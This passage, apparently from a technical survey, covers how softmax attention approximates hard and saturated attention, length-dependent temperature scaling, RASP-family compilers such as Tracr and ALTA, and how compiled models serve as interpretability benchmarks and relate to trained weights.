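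Yang and Chiang's team solve this by adding a small bonus for position and then scaling everything up. For a condition that is either true or false, position j gets a score of 3j, plus 6n if it satisfies the condition. Take the string a#bb# from the B-RASP example, where position 5 looks for the nearest earlier symbol that is not a b:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | # | b | b |
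| 3j | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Bonus of 6n | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 33 | 36 | 9 | 12 |
| Softmax weight | 0.047 | 0.953 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The head returns 0.953 where unique-hard attention would return 1. On longer strings, each tied position has about one-twentieth the weight of the one to its right, so the leaked weights form a geometric series and their total stays bounded. Yang and colleagues prove that the error is at most 4e⁻³, or about 0.2, at any length.

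A feed-forward layer can remove an error of that size completely. The function

f(x) = 2·max(0, x − ¼) − 2·max(0, x − ¾)

takes two ReLUs. It sends everything below ¼ to 0 and everything above ¾ to 1, so 0.953 becomes exactly 1. The next layer starts from exact values, and errors do not build up with depth. Rounding of this kind could not rescue the parity model, because it at most doubles the difference between two inputs. It works here because the scaled scores have already brought the error below ¼.

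With temperature 1/n and suitable position embeddings, softmax transformers can therefore recognise every language that masked unique-hard transformers recognise. However, the scores become large, since the factor of 6n is 768 for 128 tokens and 600,000 for 100,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues argue from Hahn's lemma that we should not expect any construction to need a factor that grows more slowly than n. When a model generates text from left to right, the final length is not available in advance, so their version for such models uses a temperature of 1/i² at position i.

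### The temperature a saturated transformer needs

Saturated attention can produce any average of its inputs, so its activations are not confined to 0 and 1. A value of 0.4003 may be a slightly wrong 0.4 or a correct 0.4003, and no rounding function can be right in both cases. Rounding to a fine grid is possible for inputs of limited length. A ReLU network with ℓ layers of width m has at most (2m)^ℓ linear pieces, and rounding to p bits takes at least 2ᵖ of them. Distinguishing 100,000 positions takes 17 bits, so a two-layer network would need a width of at least about 181. That width is small for a language model, but no fixed network can round finely enough for every length.

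Counts are an exception, because they are whole numbers. Suppose three of the symbols up to position i are 1s, so that uniform attention returns 3/i. A second head can then give position j a score proportional to 6j − j², which for positions 1 to 5 is 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. The score peaks at position 3, and if each position's value is its own number, the head returns approximately 3. Yang and colleagues keep the error small enough at temperature 1/n for a feed-forward layer to compare counts correctly.

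For saturated transformers in general, they control the error instead of removing it. They define the gap γ(n) of a whole model as the smallest gap in any row, in any layer, on any input of length n. It is always positive, because there are only finitely many inputs of each length. They then keep all the parameters and replace saturated attention with softmax at temperature τ. If the vectors entering a layer are already off by ε, the vectors leaving it are off by at most

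K·X·(n·exp(−γ/τ) + (X/τ)·ε),

where X is the size of the largest number in the input embeddings (or 1, if that is larger) and K does not depend on n.

The first term in the brackets is new leakage, which has the same form as the leakage formula above, with γ/τ as the gap. The second term is the effect of earlier errors, which disturb the scores. Lowering the temperature amplifies these disturbances, but only in proportion to 1/τ, while the first term shrinks exponentially. Since all of the error starts out as leakage, a low enough temperature keeps the total small.

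The main theorem gives the temperature. To bring the final error below any chosen inverse power of n, it is enough for 1/τ to be of the order of

(1/γ)·log(nX/γ).

The leakage formula suggests that the scores need a multiplier of order log n if the gap stays constant as inputs lengthen and X grows no faster than a power of n. If the gap shrinks like 1/n³, as it can in some constructions that Yang and colleagues discuss, the multiplier is of order n³ log n, or about 7 billion at n = 1,000.

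K grows exponentially with the number of layers, because the proof allows activations to grow by a fixed factor in each layer. For a model of width 4,096 whose parameters are all at most 1, that factor is about 1.4 × 10¹¹. The required multiplier depends only on the logarithm of K, so the theorem still gives a finite temperature for a deep model. But the error bound is far too loose to guarantee that the model reproduces hard attention at the temperature it actually uses.

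The theorem also starts from a saturated transformer and constructs a softmax one. Replacing the softmax in a trained model goes in the other direction, and one near-tie on one input is enough to make the gap γ tiny. Whether trained models usually have large gaps has to be measured. A proof about the modified model needs a further argument before it applies to the original.

Leakage can limit even a model built by hand. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) constructs a seven-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be made true. The transformer writes out its trial and error step by step. Errors from softmax attention prevent any fixed set of weights from handling formulas of every size, so each maximum size needs its own model.

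### Underflow

On real hardware, softmax weights can be exactly zero. Implementations usually subtract the top score from the whole row first, so a position that trails by g contributes e⁻ᵍ. In the 16-bit half-precision format, the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and anything less than half of that rounds to zero. This happens once g exceeds about 17.3. In 32-bit arithmetic the threshold is about 104, and in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a much wider range, it is about 93. (Some hardware rounds the very smallest numbers to zero as well, which lowers these thresholds.)

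If every other score is below the top score by more than the threshold, softmax gives the top position a weight of 1 and the rest 0, exactly as unique-hard attention does. If several positions tie exactly for the top score and the rest trail by more than the threshold, the result is saturated attention. Positions within the threshold keep positive weights, so underflow usually makes attention sparse without making it hard. Underflow also cannot make attention hard for every input if the inputs vary continuously, because the gap between the top two scores passes through zero wherever the top position changes.

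A weight stored as 1 doesn't prove that the other weights underflowed to 0 either. Bfloat16 keeps only about eight significant bits, so it rounds a weight of 0.999 to 1 while the other positions still have positive weights.

Li and Cotterell's fixed-precision theorem also relies on underflow, but there the weights round to zero because a head spreads them over too many positions. In half precision, an even average would have to cover more than 33 million positions for that to happen, so at ordinary lengths the zeros come from large gaps between scores.

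### Dispersion on longer inputs

A trained model has fixed weights, so its attention scores cannot keep growing as inputs get longer. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if the highest and lowest of the n scores in a row differ by δ, every attention weight in that row lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n. If δ stays bounded as n grows, all the attention weights must therefore shrink towards zero.

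They then show that δ stays bounded in a standard transformer whose input vectors come from a finite set. Continuous feed-forward layers keep the vectors within a bounded region, and attention only averages them, so the scores stay within a fixed limit however long the input is. The argument does not cover position embeddings that grow without limit.

How soon this matters depends on the spread, δ. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured an average spread of 5.69 across the heads of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. A head with that spread, attending over 4,000 tokens, can give one position at most 7 per cent of its weight. The widest spread they found in the larger Gemma 7B was 32.74, which would allow a head to stay focused over some 100 trillion tokens. In theory a head with either spread must eventually disperse, but in practice only the one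 with the smaller spread would do so.

Veličković and colleagues also trained a model with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16, then tested it on larger sets. They compared the ordinary softmax with an adaptive version, which lowers the temperature when the weights are too spread out:

| Items in the set | 16 | 256 | 1,024 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary softmax | 98.6% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 12.4% |
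| Accuracy, adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 14.0% |

The decline probably comes from both the larger number of items and the gap between the two largest, which tends to be smaller in a larger random set. The smaller gap would help explain why adjusting the temperature recovered so little.

Setting a trained model's temperature to zero is not safe either. Veličković and colleagues point out that the right item does not always get the highest score, especially in large sets. When it doesn't, softmax still gives it some weight, but hard attention discards it.

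### Scaling scores with length

Multiplying the attention scores by s·log n can remedy the leakage. The leakage term (n − 1)e⁻ᵍ then becomes roughly n^(1 − sg), which approaches zero on long inputs whenever g is larger than 1/s. Chiang and Cholak tried this with s = 1 on the task of recognizing strings that start with a 1, and their models learned it perfectly from every training length. In English-to-Vietnamese translation, the scaling made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths. When they trained on sentences of at most 20 tokens and tested on longer ones, it raised the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4.

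*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) tested the idea on language models with 162 million parameters, letting each head learn its own s. With s = 0.43, a gap of 5 guarantees the top position a weight of at least 0.996 over 128 positions and more than 0.99999 over 100,000. The ordinary softmax guarantees only 0.54 and 0.0015. Gaps below 1/s, about 2.3 here, don't guarantee this, and if all the scores in a row are within 1/s of one another, the weights still disperse.

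After training on sequences of 1,024 tokens, Nakanishi's models could retrieve a seven-digit number hidden in a text about ten times as long, while the standard transformer failed beyond short texts. The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage somewhat. To allow for longer texts, Nakanishi changed a setting of the position encoding without further training, and this change alone made the standard model worse even at lengths it had been trained on. Switching to the scaled softmax after pretraining helped, but much less than using it from the start.

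Different theoretical models give different rules for how the multiplier should grow with the number of tokens, n. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derives the logarithmic rule in a simplified model, where weaker scaling makes all tokens collapse to one direction and stronger scaling leaves each token attending only to itself. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) uses a different probabilistic model and derives a multiplier of n^(2/(d − 1)), where d is the dimension of the embeddings. From 1,000 to 100,000 tokens, the logarithmic multiplier grows by 67 per cent, while the other grows by only 16 per cent when d = 64.

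Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain that such results differ because the right multiplier depends on how the other scores are spread below the top one. For every distance t, they count the positions whose scores are within t of the top score, including the top position itself, and divide the logarithm of that count by t. The critical multiplier is the largest of these values over all t. With a much smaller multiplier, the top two weights become indistinguishable as n grows, and with a much larger one, the head concentrates on a single position.

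Suppose a row has 100,000 positions, with one competitor scoring 0.1 below the top position and all the others scoring 10 below it. The distant competitors give ln(100,000)/10, or about 1.2, and the close one gives ln(2)/0.1, or about 6.9. The critical multiplier is the larger of these values, so the close competitor determines it. At that multiplier, the close competitor still has half as much weight as the top position, and raising the top weight to 0.99 would take a multiplier of about 46. Scaling rules based on the critical value are meant to keep attention selective, but the resulting attention is still far from hard.

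Hayase and Karakida found that Qwen-7B-Chat, which was trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, predicted longer texts best when the multiplier grew roughly as (log n)² or slightly faster. They also repeated the experiment that had led Nakanishi to the logarithm, training a GPT model with 124 million parameters to learn a separate multiplier for each length. The learned values grew roughly as the square root of log n, but the two fits are not directly comparable because only Nakanishi's included a constant term.

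## Programs compiled into transformer weights

Most of the constructions so far exist only as proofs. Since 2021, researchers have also written small programming languages for transformers, and compilers that turn programs in those languages into working weights. We know which program a compiled model's attention heads carry out because the compiler built the weights from that program.

### RASP

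In *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing language. Every variable in a RASP program is a sequence with one value for each position. A program starts with the input tokens and the position numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which RASP calls indices. It builds new variables with four kinds of operation:

- Position-wise operations, such as indices + 1, compute each new value from other values at the same position. They correspond to the feed-forward network.
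- select(k, q, p) compares all pairs of positions. Position i selects position j if the condition p holds between kⱼ and qᵢ. The resulting table of true/false values is a selector.
- aggregate(S, v) gives each position the average of v over the positions it selects, or a default value if it selects none.
- selector_width(S) counts the positions that each position selects.

A select followed by an aggregate corresponds to one attention head. Weiss and colleagues have in mind a head that gives similar scores to all selected pairs and strongly negative scores to the rest, which amounts to saturated attention. B-RASP, described above, copies from one selected position instead of averaging over all of them. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer's layers run a fixed number of times.

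A two-line program computes a histogram, which tells each position how often its token occurs in the input:

same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)

hist = selector_width(same)

Since a head can only average, the count takes a trick. It uses a beginning-of-sequence token, a fixed marker placed before the real input. Every position selects the marker as well as its matches, and the head averages a variable that is 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else. A position with w matches therefore gets x = 1/(1 + w), and a feed-forward step computes 1/x − 1, which is w. On the input aba, the program runs as follows:

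| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | marker | a | b | a |
| Selected positions | 0 | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 2 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Average, x | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Count, 1/x − 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

On the input abb, position 1 would select only the marker and itself. The route depends on the tokens, as it should if selections are to act as branches.

Weiss and colleagues' own compiler works out how many layers and heads a RASP program needs, but it does not produce weights. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, identify three of RASP's assumptions that make this difficult. RASP assumes saturated attention and allows any condition on a query and a key, while a real attention score has to be a dot product. It also assumes that a feed-forward network can compute any computable function.

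### Tracr, stage by stage

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that does produce weights, for a standard decoder-only transformer without layer normalisation. Their main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are x's:

is_x = (tokens == "x")

prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)

frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)

For the input xacx, the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

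Tracr first turns the program into a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take. The user has to fix the vocabulary and the maximum length in advance, so there are finitely many inputs and each variable has finitely many values. With at most three tokens, frac_prevs can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. Tracr's list for a variable includes every value that occurs and may include some that never do.

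Each variable then gets its own directions in the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. A categorical variable with m possible values takes up m directions, with a 1 in the direction of its current value and 0 in the others. A numerical variable takes up one direction and is stored as a plain number. Each variable keeps its directions through all the layers, even if the program uses it only once. The example model has 14 dimensions, with 12 for the input embeddings and one each for is_x and frac_prevs.

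This encoding makes it easy to turn a selector into attention scores. Tracr builds a matrix with a row for every possible query value and a column for every possible key value, and enters 1 where the condition holds and 0 where it does not. For prevs with three positions, the matrix is:

| | Key 0 | Key 1 | Key 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Query 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Query 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

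Multiplying the matrix by a query vector and a key vector picks out a single entry. A dot-product score can therefore express any condition on two categorical variables, which deals with the second of RASP's assumptions.

Scores of 1, 1 and 0 would give softmax weights of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, which is far from saturated, so Tracr multiplies all scores by 100. RASP also allows a position to select nothing, but softmax weights must add up to 1. Tracr therefore uses the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token as a default target and gives it a score of 50, halfway between selected and unselected positions. If a position selects anything, the selected positions score 50 more than BOS, and BOS gets a weight of at most about 10⁻²². If it selects nothing, BOS scores 50 more than all the others and gets practically all the weight. For heads that should always include BOS, as in the histogram, Tracr raises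 its score to 100.

As the previous section showed, near-ties can make the required scaling enormous, but they cannot occur here because every score is 0, ½ or 1 before scaling. If the highest scaled score exceeds the others by 50, only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the attention weight falls on the wrong positions, even when there are a million of them.

Tracr builds feed-forward lookup tables for position-wise operations on categorical variables. If an operation has two inputs, the first layer identifies the pair of values and the second returns the matching output. For numerical variables, the first layer sorts the input into buckets around the possible values, and the second returns the output for that bucket. In the histogram, x can only be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the network looks up 1/x − 1 instead of computing a reciprocal. The buckets should also keep tiny errors from softmax from changing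 the output.

Finally, Tracr assigns the operations to layers so that each operation runs after those it depends on, and assembles the weight matrices. The example has two attention layers and two feed-forward layers, but the first attention layer and the last feed-forward layer do nothing and are included only because the two kinds of layer have to alternate.

### Tracr's restrictions on RASP

Tracr fixes the vocabulary and sequence length and requires every query and key to be categorical. A head can average a numerical variable over several positions, but it can read a categorical variable only if it selects a single position.

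RASP also lets programmers join selectors with "and", "or" and "not", but Tracr supports this only in simple cases where the selectors use the same variables. Adding two 0/1 score matrices gives a pair of positions a score of 2 if both conditions hold and 1 if only one does. This works for "and", because after scaling all the weight goes to the pairs that score 2. But it fails for "or", because a position that scores 2 takes the weight away from those that score 1, when all of them should count equally. Lindner and colleagues prove that when the two selectors use separate variables, no score matrix solves the problem except for very simple conditions. A programmer can get around this by merging the two variables into one, but if each has 50 values, the merged variable needs 2,500 directions.

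With such workarounds, Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for every task in the original RASP paper, including sorting and checking brackets. They say it is unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model this way. RASP programs return one definite output, whereas a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and many of its parts only slightly raise or lower those probabilities.

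### C-RASP, where counting replaces selection

Yang and Chiang's language C-RASP avoids the sharpening step altogether. It has true/false variables and whole-number variables, and only one operation moves information between positions. That operation, #[j ≤ i] P(j), counts the positions up to i where P is true. Everything else happens within a single position, such as adding or comparing counts and combining truth values. The following program checks whether a string of brackets is balanced:

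A(i) := #[j ≤ i] Open(j)

B(i) := #[j ≤ i] Close(j)

V(i) := A(i) < B(i)

C(i) := #[j ≤ i] V(j)

D(i) := (C(i) = 0) ∧ (A(i) = B(i))

V marks a violation, a point where more brackets have closed than opened. The string is balanced if there are no violations and the totals agree at the end. On the string)( the totals agree, but there is a violation at position 3:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
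| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| A, opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B, closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| V, violation here | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C, violations so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D, balanced up to here | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention output for A | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2/5 |

The last row shows how attention implements a count. As in the majority construction, all-zero query and key matrices give every visible position the same weight. At position i, the visible positions are the i symbols so far and a beginning-of-sequence token, so each has weight 1/(i + 1). If the value is 1 where P is true and 0 elsewhere, the head returns the count divided by i + 1. Yang and Chiang store truth values as −1 and 1, so they need an extra rescaling step. All counts at a position have the same denominator, so comparing the fractions gives the same result as comparing the counts.

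Yang and Chiang prove that every C-RASP program compiles into a softmax transformer that has no position embeddings and is correct on strings of any length. A count that depends on another count needs an additional layer, so the bracket program needs two layers.

The proof relies on idealised layer normalisation. A comparison at position i produces ±0.5/(i + 1), which shrinks at later positions, and normalisation scales it back up to ±1. With the small constant that real implementations add (0.00001 in the earlier example), the value at position 1,000 would be about ±0.16 instead of ±1. A later head that counts these values would then give late positions too little influence.

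C-RASP also loses some abilities by giving up selection. Yang and Chiang suspect that it cannot check whether a string has two a's in a row, which B-RASP can do. But B-RASP cannot check whether brackets are balanced.

In a compiled C-RASP model, every head spreads its weight evenly over all visible positions on every input. Softmax and saturated attention are therefore identical, and there is only one route for each input length. The program makes all its decisions in comparisons, which the feed-forward networks compute with ReLUs. A model can thus be perfectly saturated without having any branches in its attention.

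### ALTA and other compilers

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, added loops. An ALTA model uses the same weights in every layer, so it can repeat a step until a stopping condition is met. One of their programs computes parity by passing a result along the string. Each position starts with its own bit and waits until its left neighbour is done. It then flips its bit if the neighbour's result is 1. For the input 101, the second position finishes in the first layer and the third in the second layer. The results are 1, 1 and 0, and the final 0 means that the number of 1s is even. A string of length N takes N − 1 layers. (The hand-built solver for logical formulas mentioned earlier gets its loop in another way, by writing out intermediate steps as text.)

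ALTA also replaces Tracr's lookup tables with rules of the form "if these variables have these values, change that one". Variables that no rule changes keep their values. This matters for large programs because a full table over N variables with K values each has Kᴺ entries. Shaw and colleagues wrote a program for SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but the compiled feed-forward network needs fewer than 2,000 hidden neurons. The model does need many layers, up to 512 for the longest commands.

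ALTA's attention works much like Tracr's. A position selects another if the other position's key equals its query or belongs to a set of values that the query specifies. A scaling factor makes the softmax approximate this selection.

Other languages target models that generate text from left to right. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) compiles programs into such transformers from PSL, a language modelled on the rule-based "production systems" of cognitive science. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) defines RASP-L, a restricted RASP in which no position can use later ones. RASP-L is meant to describe which programs transformers learn easily, not to produce weights.

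### Test cases with known answers

Interpretability researchers try to work out which algorithm a trained network uses. They rarely know the right answer, so they can't easily tell whether a method has found it. With a compiled model, they can check the method's result against the source code.

Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled 121 RASP programs in *TracrBench*. A version of GPT-4 wrote 49 of them correctly, and the researchers wrote the rest by hand. They checked each program against ordinary Python code on 1,000 random inputs of at most 10 items, then ran the same test on the transformer compiled from it. Most of the programs use between 3 and 10 RASP functions. The largest models have 2.7 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model.

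Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the collection for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them. In their view, a method that works on trained transformers should also work on compiled ones, so failure is evidence against it. Passing is weaker evidence in its favor, because compiled weights are much simpler than trained ones. Lindner and colleagues also describe such tests as a minimum requirement, but they add that failure is not conclusive, because a good method might depend on some feature of trained models that compiled ones lack.

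Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to make the test models more realistic. They trained new transformers to carry out known algorithms, 85 from compiled Tracr models and one from an earlier study of GPT-2. Each head and feed-forward layer in the original model has a counterpart in the new transformer. During training, they ran both models on the same input but replaced the outputs of one component and its counterpart with their outputs on a different input. They then adjusted the new transformer so that its final output changed in the same way as the original model's.

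This alone doesn't stop components without a counterpart from contributing to the computation. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the outputs of those components and penalise any change in the result. They trained the 16 models used in their evaluation until each passed both kinds of test on every validation example. The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks.

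On these models, Gupta and colleagues compared five methods for finding the components responsible for a behaviour. ACDC, an automatic search method, clearly outperformed another method, though it had been hard to tell which was better in an earlier comparison on other models. However, the models Gupta and colleagues used offer weaker guarantees than Tracr's that attention can be read as program branches. Their training tests what each component contributes to the output, but doesn't require a head's attention weights to match the original selector.

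Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, later used the same training method to test a way of telling whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, four by sorting the numbers and two by counting them, and trained 100 variants of each. Because they knew which algorithm each program used, they could check the method's results. On their similarity measure, which runs from 0 to 1, pairs of models within the sorting group averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting model averaged 0.01.

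Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, tried to recover the source code itself. They generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them with Tracr, and trained another transformer to translate the weights back into code. They tested it on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In one, the decompiler wrote the whole program itself. In the other, it predicted each piece of code after seeing the correct code up to that point:

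| | Writing the whole program | Shown the correct code so far |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | 26% | 30% |
| Compiles without errors | 91% | 60% |
| Behaves like the original | 73% | 41% |

The left column is the fairer test, since nobody has the correct code when decompiling an unknown model. Even so, the 73 per cent may somewhat overstate how well the decompiler works. In a sample of 10,000 programs from the dataset, about 60 per cent behaved like at least one other, so the training data probably contained equivalents of many test programs. The decompiler is also about a thousand times larger than the models it decompiles. Thurnherr and Riesen expect the method to struggle with ordinary trained weights, which are dense and show much less structure.

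### Compiled weights and trained weights

Like the existence proofs discussed earlier, a compiled model shows that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. Trained weights look different from compiled ones. Most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, and every variable has its own directions, whereas trained networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap (superposition). Tracr and ALTA also leave out layer normalisation.

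Tracr separates the attention scores of selected and unselected positions by 100, whereas the average spread of scores measured in Gemma 2B was 5.69.

To compare compiled programs with learned solutions, Weiss and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks such as reversing and sorting, using the number of layers and heads that their compiler predicted. The models exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on nearly all the tasks, but they did not always use the compiled solution. The RASP program for reversal first finds the length of the input by attending evenly to every position, then has each position select its mirror image. In the trained model, the second-layer head matched the program, but the first-layer head attended more to the last position than to the others. For sorting, models with one layer fewer than the program needs still averaged 99 per cent accuracy. They seem to have counted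 how often each token occurred and rebuilt the sorted list from the counts.

Weiss and colleagues found that a model can learn attention patterns close to those of the compiled program when training also rewards it for reproducing them. This held on all three tasks they tried.

Training can also move a model away from the program it started with. Lindner and colleagues compressed Tracr models by training a single matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights frozen. The example model from above worked just as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs as the original's, so the source code no longer described exactly what the model did. It seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the original used a separate direction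 for each possible position.

Shaw and colleagues found a larger discrepancy with parity. They trained transformers on strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40 bits. The models generalised to some longer strings but failed on those with more 1s than they had seen in training. A different ALTA program behaves the same way if it keeps only the rules that the training strings require. That program adds up the 1s in a single layer and looks up whether the total is odd or even. It needs 31 rules, while the step-by-step program needs only 7 and works at any length. Training thus favoured the program with fewer layers over the one with fewer rules. On SCAN, models still generalised poorly even with up to 256 encoder layers and 256 decoder layers.

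## Whether training drives attention toward saturation

Tracr's attention is nearly saturated because the compiler multiplies every attention score by 100. Ordinary training has no such step, but it would have the same effect if it kept making the weights larger. Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) argued in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* that the weights do keep growing. Merrill later proved that saturated transformers stay within TC⁰, and if training pushes models toward saturation, that limit may also apply to trained models.

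### Growing weights in T5

A network's parameter norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Merrill and colleagues computed it for 104 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of T5-base, a Google language model with 220 million parameters. The norm grew almost exactly in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps. The norms of later layers grew faster than those of earlier ones, but all followed a square-root curve. The norm also grew in every 38-million-parameter model the researchers trained on two small text collections.

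Merrill and colleagues define the saturated version of a network f with weights θ as the limit of f(x; cθ) as c goes to infinity. For an attention head, this limit is saturated attention. They prove that if the weights at training step t approach c(t)·θ′, where c(t) grows without limit and θ′ is a fixed vector with no zero entries, then the network approaches a saturated network on every input. Under this assumption, all weights grow at the same rate, up to a constant factor.

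To measure how close real models had come to saturation, they compared each one with a copy whose weights were all 1,000 times larger. By their analysis, which leaves out bias terms, attention scores grow with roughly the fourth power of this multiplier, so a factor of 1,000 multiplies them by about 10¹². Even a gap of 10⁻¹⁰ between two scores then becomes about 100. They ran 100 sentences through both versions and calculated the cosine similarity between the two versions' vectors in each layer, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

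In the final layer, the similarity was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet, lower for BERT, and 0.65 for RoBERTa, although RoBERTa's previous layer reached 0.94. Untrained versions of these models scored about 0, except for T5. The small models reached 1.00 after training.

Merrill and colleagues then multiplied the weights of the small Penn Treebank models by a large constant and counted how many positions each head attended to. The heads fell into two main groups, one attending to about one position and the other to about 41, the average number of visible positions. Heads in the first group can retrieve an item, and those in the second can average and therefore count. The multiplication alone would produce much of the first group, because it moves all the attention to one position in any head whose top scores don't tie. The second group is better evidence, because the scores in those heads must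 have been almost equal before the multiplication.

### Problems with the inference

T5's norm could have grown without its weights growing uniformly. Merrill and colleagues also cite the similarity between successive checkpoints, which quickly approached 1, as evidence that the direction of the weight vector was settling, but a random walk would produce the same pattern. When each update is perpendicular to the current weights, the squared lengths add up, so updates of constant size make the norm grow as the square root of the number of steps. With 104 evenly spaced checkpoints, the last two would have a similarity of 0.995. The similarity between the halfway point and the end would be only about 0.71, and the direction would never settle.

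T5's training updates were nearly perpendicular to its weights, although training was not a random walk. The cosine similarity between updates and weights peaked at about 0.15 and then fell toward 0. Merrill and colleagues use this to explain the square-root growth. Comparing early and late checkpoints would better test whether the weights' direction converged.

*MERIT* (2025), which proposes an optimiser for large-batch training, gives a reason to doubt uniform growth in attention itself. It reports a very large gap between the largest entries of the query and key matrices and their overall norms. Controlling the overall norm did not stop the largest entries from growing sharply.

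Cosine similarity can also hide large differences. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.9 differ by 45 per cent of that length, and at 0.65 they differ by 84 per cent. A value of 1.00 may be rounded up from 0.995, which corresponds to a difference of 10 per cent. A single large coordinate can also dominate the result. If two vectors share one coordinate of 100 and their other 767 coordinates are unrelated numbers of typical size 1, their similarity is about 0.93, although they agree on only one coordinate. Trained transformers do contain a few such very large values, which researchers call massive activations.

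*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) mentions a similar problem with CKA, another measure of similarity between representations. CKA can fail to detect the deletion of all but the ten largest components, even though classifiers trained on the representations become less accurate.

Merrill and colleagues compared hidden vectors, which also carry information that has bypassed attention. They did not compare attention weights or predictions. A later survey, *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021), concludes from a cosine similarity of 1.00 that the small models' attention patterns "essentially implement" hard attention. The cosine similarity alone cannot establish this, though it is plausible.

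The large models in the study date from 2018 and 2019, and its results have conflicting implications for today's models. RoBERTa was more saturated than BERT, which has nearly the same architecture, and Merrill and colleagues suggest that this is because RoBERTa trained for longer. But they noticed that the small versions of the pretrained models tended to be more saturated than the base versions. Current language models have trained for far longer than RoBERTa, but they are also far larger.

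### Max-margin token selection

Other theoretical work does not assume that all weights grow together, and examines whether training still makes attention select one token. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies a classifier with one attention head, one trainable query vector p and two possible labels. Its main results keep the value of each token fixed. The output is a weighted average of these values, so moving weight to the token whose value pushes the output most strongly toward the correct label always lowers the loss. Softmax never gives that token a weight of exactly 1, so p can always reduce the loss further by growing.

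The direction in which p grows solves a simple geometric problem: find the shortest vector p such that

p · (k* − kⱼ) ≥ 1

for every other token j in every training input, where k* is the key of the selected token in that input. The left side is the difference between two attention scores. The solution is therefore the direction that gives the largest guaranteed gap for a given length of p. Machine-learning researchers call this the max-margin direction.

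In one of Tarzanagh and colleagues' examples, the useful token has the key (−0.1, 1) and the other two have the keys (0, 0) and (1, 0). The max-margin direction points almost straight up. If p has length 1 in that direction, the useful token gets a weight of 0.59. At length 5 it gets 0.99, and at length 10 more than 0.9999.

The result holds for losses that keep falling as the output moves toward the correct label, including the logistic loss. Under gradient descent, p grows without limit if all the less useful tokens are equally useful, but the proof that it reaches the best direction covers only a single training example. With more examples, or with tokens that vary in usefulness, gradient descent can settle on a token that is more useful than its closest competitors but not the most useful overall, so the token a head selects may depend on where training started. When the values are trainable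 too, the analysis covers the best solution for each limit on the size of the weights as that limit grows, rather than the path of gradient descent.

Hardening can also be very slow. Once a head has a gap of g, the gradient that widens the gap is proportional to the remaining leakage, about e⁻ᵍ. Under plain gradient descent, the gap therefore grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, and widening it by 2.3 takes about ten times as much training. As the leakage formula showed, a text ten times longer needs a gap about 2.3 wider to keep leakage the same, so that much extra training only offsets the added length.

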